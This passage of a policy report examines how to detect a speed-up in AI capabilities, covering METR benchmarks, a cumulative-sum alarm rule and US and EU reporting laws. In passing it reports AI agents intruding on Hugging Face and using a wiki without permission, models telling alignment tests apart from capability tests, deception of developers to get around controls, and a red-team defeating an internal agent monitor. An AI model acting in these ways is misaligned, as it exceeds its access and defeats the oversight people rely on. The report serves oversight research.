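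In controlled trials, researchers avoid the guesswork by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI and comparing the results. But METR explained in February that such trials are getting harder to run. Developers hold back work they expect AI to speed up, so a trial can miss the tasks where AI helps most. Many also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on a single task a poor measure of their output. Trials may therefore underestimate the gain, while surveys probably overestimate it.

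### METR's update of November 2026

By May, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure time horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks.

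The exponential trend continued on tasks where a computer can check the answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would go from 16-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in less than five months, and METR would have to keep adding longer tasks to maintain the measure.

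Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to work on is the last part of research that AI cannot do, these tasks could give more warning of full automation than another coding benchmark.

If every model fails a test, the results don't show how close each one came to passing. METR would learn more by recording how bad the models' designs are, for example by asking staff to rank them against designs by junior researchers.

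### What makes benchmark readings unreliable

When models can do nearly all the tasks in a test, a few lucky successes can change the result a lot. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, this more than twelvefold range covers over a year of progress, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the pace changed last quarter.

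Changing the tasks can also look like a change in the pace of progress, as it did when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026. Anyone using this measure for an alarm would have to recalculate the old scores with the new tasks before comparing them with new scores.

Labs can also train models for the kinds of task in a test. *How to game the METR plot* argues that labs focus on cybersecurity and machine learning for commercial reasons, and that METR's longer tasks came mostly from these fields. Only 14 tasks were in the length range that mattered most for models at the time, so getting one or two more right could noticeably raise a model's time horizon.

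Ho and colleagues looked for this effect across many benchmarks. They compared scores on benchmarks where a major lab had published its own results with scores on benchmarks that no lab had reported. Models did slightly better on the first group, by the equivalent of two to three months of progress, but a random split of the benchmarks could easily have produced a gap that large. This is mildly reassuring about models up to 2025, though it does not rule out tuning to a particular test.

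Even an accurate overall score can hide the change that matters. On the public ECI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led because of a record 170 in maths, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone worried about automated AI research should probably watch the software score separately.

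A high score may also overstate how useful a model is. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. METR researchers also found in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment from tests of capability, so their behaviour in a test may not match their behaviour elsewhere.

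Real-world results avoid some of these problems. METR researchers have looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. They have also studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and separated the improvements made by people from those made by AI agents. Outsiders can follow such records without a lab's permission. But discoveries also depend on effort, as the surge in reported software flaws after the release of Claude Mythos Preview showed, and a contest with a small model may not capture what matters for large ones.

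### The cumulative-sum rule

The obvious alarm rule is to react to any release with an unusually large gain, but this would miss a series of releases that were each only somewhat better than expected. A cumulative-sum rule adds up the surplus from one release to the next:

*S = max(0, previous S + observed gain − expected gain − k)*

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h. The allowance k keeps small surpluses from adding up, so S tends to fall back while progress is normal. Because S cannot fall below zero, a few weak releases cannot build up a deficit that would hide a later acceleration.

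Suppose a lab releases a new record-setting model every two months. The ECI has risen by about 15.5 points a year since 2024, so the expected gain is 2.6 points per release. Suppose the pace then doubles to 5.2 points per release. Individual gains vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds fall within 2 points of it. A common choice for k is half the difference between the two paces, or 1.3, so S rises only when a release gains more than 3.9 points.

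In this made-up series, the pace doubles from the fourth release:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| S | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 9.2 |

With h = 4, the alarm comes at release 7, the fourth at the new pace. With h = 8, it comes at release 10, the seventh at that pace. The second release gains 4.4 points by chance, but S immediately returns to zero.

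These delays are typical. A standard approximation for the average number of releases before an alarm is:

*(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)*

Here d is the average gain minus the expected gain and k, divided by the standard deviation, and b is h divided by the standard deviation, plus 1.166. With h = 4, b is 3.166. After the pace doubles, d is 0.65 and the formula gives 3.7 releases. If the pace has not changed, d is −0.65 and the average wait for a false alarm is about 66 releases. (When d is exactly zero, the formula becomes b².)

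| Situation | Releases until alarm, h = 4 | Releases until alarm, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles | 4 | 7 |
| Pace rises by half | 10 | 27 |
| Pace unchanged (false alarm) | 66 | About 970 |
| Pace unchanged, standard deviation of 3 points (false alarm) | 15 | About 60 |

With a release every two months, the lower threshold detects a doubling of the pace after about seven months and raises a false alarm once in 11 years. The higher threshold takes more than 13 months, but its false alarms are about 160 years apart. Both are slow to detect a moderate acceleration. If the pace rises by half, the higher threshold takes more than four years to detect it.

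The calculation assumes that releases are evenly spaced, that the expected gain is correct, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Assuming independence probably overstates the risk of false alarms, because a model that scores too high by luck makes the next gain look smaller. But a standard deviation of 2 points may be too low. Anthropic's 95% range for Claude Mythos 5, about 157 to 165, implies an error of about 2 points in a single score, and a gain is the difference between two scores, so it includes the errors in both.

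The rule also reacts to jumps. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend, which would have raised S from zero to 4.5 in one step. Only the lower threshold would have triggered an alarm. Mythos 5 then gained about as much as the old trend predicted, so S would have fallen by k, to about 3.2. The alarm would probably have been wrong as a sign of acceleration, but it would have correctly indicated that something unusual had happened.

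### How this compares with Epoch AI's simulations

Ho and colleagues tested a different rule on simulated data. They generated models and benchmarks, made capability growth speed up at a known date, and fitted two straight lines to the estimated scores of the best models. The rule raised an alarm when the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

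That is much faster than the seven or 13 months above, partly because the simulations had far more data. Their standard set-up had about 60 models a year, while the cumulative-sum example has six releases. The simulations also assumed that new benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate. In reality, benchmark designers have struggled to keep up, and the shortage of hard tests would be worst during an acceleration. Raising the noise in the simulations from half its normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

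The speed also came with many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the rule detected one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Epoch AI reported the two to three months in its summary for general readers but left out the false alarms. They matter to anyone who has to act, because if one period in five contained an acceleration and the rule caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct.

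For comparison, the cumulative-sum rule would have roughly a 36% chance of at least one false alarm over five years of releases with h = 4, and about a 3% chance with h = 8. Not all the simulated periods were five years long, so these percentages do not show which rule is better.

Ho and colleagues also ran their rule on real data. It detected the April 2024 break, after which capabilities improved 1.95 times as fast, but raised no alarm because the threshold was 2. A government told only "no acceleration" would not have known how close the result was to the threshold, much as readers of Anthropic's August report could not tell that its estimate was just below 2. Whoever runs an alarm rule should therefore publish the measured value as well as whether it triggered the alarm.

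The researchers recommend using their method to flag possible accelerations for investigation. An institution could do this by using both thresholds of the cumulative-sum rule. When S passed 4, analysts would check indicators with different weaknesses, such as the lab's use of computing power or a repeated staff survey, as payroll figures could have been used to check the Sahm rule in 2024. The institution would declare an acceleration when S passed 8, or earlier if the other evidence was strong. An investigation does far less harm than a mistaken declaration, so a false alarm at the first threshold every decade or so would be easy to accept.

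The analysts would also have to keep the expected gain fixed until an alarm went off. If they updated it after every release, they would gradually come to expect the faster pace, and S might never reach either threshold.

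## Reporting duties and outside access

An institution can apply an alarm rule only to readings it receives, and labs see most of the early indicators first. As of December 2026, labs must report some information about their models to governments, but these duties are triggered by a large training run, a release, an incident or a set date. No AI law reviewed here requires a report simply because a model is much more capable than expected.

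### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds but takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

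The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Act's strictest duties for these models cover those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

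| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: public report | Release of a new model | By the release | Not covered |
| California and New York: confidential risk summary | Calendar | Every three months, or another agreed or chosen schedule | Covered |
| California: incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Covered |
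| New York: incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Covered |
| EU: notification | Training run above the threshold | Two weeks | Mostly not covered |
| EU: incident report | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Mostly not covered |

Both states also require labs to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly, as one of four events: someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a person is hurt; a lab loses control of a model and a person is hurt; a catastrophic risk becomes real harm; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will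 cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

It also matters when each deadline starts. California's 15 days run from when the lab discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the lab determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A lab in New York therefore cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its own assessment, as governments can under the International Health Regulations. But a deadline that depends on the developer's knowledge can still start late. OpenAI took several days to learn that its own agents were behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and no such deadline would have started before then.

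### Would the changes of 2026 have triggered a report?

California's law was already in force when Anthropic's staff began to use Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February. The model's hacking skill was not an incident, so the 15-day rule did not apply. The law required a public report only when Anthropic made the model available to others. Anthropic did so on 7 April and published the system card the same day.

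California could have learned about the model earlier only from the quarterly risk summary. If the reporting dates were unrelated to the model's progress, there was a 46% chance (42 out of 91) that one would fall within the 42 days before the announcement. Even then, the state might have learned little, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, and its content depends on what the lab chose to assess. The law also lets a lab set another reasonable schedule, whereas New York's office has to agree to any such change.

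The definition of catastrophic risk also covers hacking only in part. It includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That clause doesn't cover attacks in which a skilled criminal closely directs the model, even though the risk of such attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview.

Neither California's nor New York's law would have required Anthropic to report that AI was doubling the pace of its research. A developer might mention faster research in a summary because it could increase the risk that a model escapes the developer's control. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that defines capability thresholds, but neither expressly requires them to report when a model crosses one. California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject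 to the heavier duties. New York can fine a lab up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The EU notification would have come earlier but conveyed less. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. But many models have passed that threshold, so a notification gives little information about what a new one can do. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A lab that uses an unreleased model to write the code behind its products might therefore be covered, but the wording is open to dispute.

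The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a forecast. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and explain their assumptions. This would give the Commission an expected date to compare with the actual one. But each lab chooses its own tiers, and could define them so broadly that a large jump stays within one.

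### The missing federal duty

Congress has not required frontier labs to report capabilities. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs and safety test results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a 2025 comment on the Trump administration's AI plans, METR recommended that the government prepare to require reports of training runs and deployments above some scale, and that it measure how far leading developers had automated their research. That measurement would have covered the change Anthropic declared in November 2026.

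According to ML Strategies, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed a centre for sharing information about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure. The centre could spread warnings quickly, but it would not oblige labs to issue them.

Federal policy could also weaken the state duties. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, according to Alston & Bird. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress could replace the state rules with a stronger national duty, or remove them and put little in their place.

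### Why a prospectus carried the news

The public learned from Anthropic's prospectus, which securities law required for a different purpose, that the company had crossed its research threshold. A prospectus must not misstate or omit facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. If it does, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A company therefore has a strong reason to correct its prospectus when the facts change.

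US courts have held that a company can also mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. This may be why Anthropic warned that it might be late to recognise a significant acceleration, then added a week later that it already had been.

Securities law has two advantages over the AI laws. It covers anything important to investors, including models that only staff can use, and the disclosure is public. But it applied in November partly by luck. If Anthropic had planned its share sale for a year later, it would have had no prospectus to amend. A lab that stays private has no comparable duty to the general public, and a lab inside a much larger company, such as Google DeepMind, might cross a threshold that matters for safety but not for the share price.

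Listed companies have to publish quarterly results and report certain events within four business days. These events include a change of auditor and an important cybersecurity breach, but not a capability jump. Investors may be satisfied to learn that research is speeding up, while a safety agency would also want to know which models caused it and how far people still control the work.

### Easterly's weekly council

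In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed a faster route, an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the labs would join senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and openly available models.

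The council would ask which plausible explanation of the signals was the most dangerous, and what the government should do now if it were true. After each meeting, it would write a classified assessment covering the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps in knowledge and possible steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official who was accountable for what happened next. That person could order more government tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

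Easterly's proposal covers new capabilities as well as accidents, so Mythos Preview would have qualified. About six of the proposed meetings would have taken place between the start of Mythos Preview's internal use and its announcement. About 12 would have taken place between August, when Anthropic privately estimated its research pace, and November, when it published the estimate. Having a named official also addresses the problem of February 2020, when WHO had declared an emergency and most governments still did little.

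Easterly argues that the council would need no new agency or law, and points to an existing group in which her former agency shares threat information with technology companies. The council could therefore start quickly, but without a law, a lab could withhold whatever it liked. Her evidence that competitors will cooperate comes from defence against common attackers, and a lab may be less willing to tell competitors how good its next model is. Meeting each lab separately would reduce this problem.

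Asking for the most dangerous explanation could also wear out the official who receives the answers. If the council presents one alarming scenario a week and two a year describe a real change, 50 of the 52 warnings are false alarms. The official would learn to discount them, much as Israeli officers could discount a devil's advocate who always objected. The council could avoid this by giving each scenario a probability, checking later how often it had been right, and saying when nothing needed to be done, which would be most weeks.

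### The US-China incident channel

An AI accident can also be mistaken for an attack by another country. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If an AI system from one country broke into computers in the other, the first country's government could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the break-in.

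A channel for incidents might not carry news of a capability jump, and each government has reasons to keep such news from the other. The US government also could not warn China about an American lab's system until the lab had recognised the problem and told officials.

### METR's proposals for informing the public

Easterly's assessments would be classified, and the summaries that labs send to the states are confidential. METR has published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of frontier AI. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises an earlier METR proposal, under which developers would share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, including models they never release. If publishing this information in full would be harmful, they could share it with a government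 body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary instead.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that publication matters at this stage because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Labs also do not make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Both gaps make it hard for outside evaluators to verify labs' safety claims or audit their compliance, as many people want them to. If only a few evaluators see the evidence, other researchers cannot find the evaluators' mistakes or develop better methods.

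An auditor can give a short verdict on a company's accounts because accountants agree on what a correct set of accounts looks like. There is no such agreement on how to measure AI research acceleration. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis, and a one-word verdict would have hidden that variation.

### Trade secrets and leaks

Labs object that reports could reveal trade secrets. The state laws address most of this concern. Labs may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The confidential summaries are exempt from public records requests. A late change to the California bill removed assessments of internal models from the public reports, according to a California Legislature analysis.

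When warnings are confidential, the people who need to prepare may never hear them. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a New York regulator has urged banks and insurers to treat the launch of a powerful model as a possible reason to update their risk assessments. With Mythos Preview, a bank that followed this advice would have started reviewing its risks six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model. New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator and may pass the labs' summaries to other government bodies, but the law does not provide for telling the banks.

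Every additional recipient of a report also makes a leak more likely. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, so that each state wouldn't have to collect the same information. But if each of 20 agencies had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%.

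A leak that speeds up a rival is the most serious danger, because a safety report would then help cause the acceleration it was meant to reveal. The harm depends on what leaks. Details of a training method could save competitors months. An index score or a statement that a lab has crossed a threshold does not show how the lab achieved the result, though it may encourage competitors by proving that the result is possible. A capability report can usually leave out the method, but an outside evaluator may need it to explain an acceleration.

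### Too many reports, and reports that leave things out

Agencies may also receive more reports than they can read. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state has since added people elsewhere, in a new enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026) and a centre that will study whether AI systems are safe (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

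A small expert staff could carefully read quarterly summaries from five large labs, which would total only 20 a year. Reports of every near miss would be much harder to manage. Independent evaluators already have too much to read. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to read and answer all the safety claims developers make.

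Agencies also depend on labs to tell the truth. Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An accurate report can still leave out the most useful fact. Anthropic's public report in August, for example, omitted how close its estimate was to the threshold. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki without permission, and writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months before the public did. The state definitions might not have required OpenAI to report the incident if nobody was hurt.

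A duty to report findings can discourage labs from looking, because a lab that runs fewer assessments has less to report. According to the PulseAugur summary, METR recognised this risk in its own proposal. Regulators could avoid it by requiring specific measurements, such as scores on an agreed set of tests, whatever else the lab decides to study.

### Confidential access for evaluators

Outside evaluators can check what a lab reports and sometimes discover things the lab does not know. In autumn 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. METR reports that they found several new weaknesses.

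METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach with four labs at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested internal models, could read their written reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals none of a lab's secrets and lets readers judge how much they are missing.

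The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March, so it overlapped with the first three weeks in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely. Evaluators can therefore be inside a lab during a capability jump. But METR was studying whether AI agents could cause harm within the companies and had no public duty to announce a jump.

Outside access has so far depended on the labs' consent. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models even during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law requires only that labs describe how they use outside assessors. The audits would have checked whether labs followed their own safety rules, so a capability jump that broke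 no rule could have gone unreported.

### Protected disclosure by staff

Employees may notice a problem before any scheduled report covers it. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. The California State Assembly cited the letter when it considered protection for staff.

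California's law now forbids labs from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. Large labs have to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

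California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. A researcher who trains models might see a jump first and still have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

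All these rules protect reports of danger or lawbreaking. An employee who knew only that a new model performed far above the trend, or that a private estimate was just below a threshold, might have no protection for saying so. Legislators could add a narrow right to tell a designated official about unreported capability results. Protection would have helped the doctors in Wuhan more than the Israeli sergeant whose warnings about Hamas reached officers who did not believe them.

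### A report triggered by capability

The existing duties could be combined with one that starts when a model's measured capability rises. The designs would have worked differently with Mythos Preview:

| Design | When officials would have learned of the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report every three months | Up to 13 weeks after internal use began | Long wait if a jump follows a report |
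| Report after a set rise in capability | Within days of the first reliable tests | Needs tests that are still hard enough |
| Evaluators inside the lab | During their stay, if they had access to the model | Few evaluators, and labs can refuse |
| Protected disclosure by staff | Whenever an employee decided to speak | Nobody may be worried enough |

Suppose a lab had to report within three days whenever an internal model scored 5 points higher on a capability index than the last model it had reported. At a pace of 15.5 points a year, this would produce a report about every four months. If the pace doubled, reports would arrive about every two months without any change to the rule. A jump like that of Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above the trend, would trigger a report immediately.

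The lab would still run the tests, so evaluators would need to repeat some of them. A quarterly report would still be necessary in case the index missed an important skill. The report could be short, giving only the score, its uncertainty, the test date and how many staff were using the model. This would reveal much less to a rival than an account of how the lab had built the model.

New York might be able to introduce such a duty without passing another law. The New York State Senate bill authorises the AI office to consider further reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The office could test the duty first with the labs that must register by 1 January 2027, though a federal law overriding state rules could end the test.
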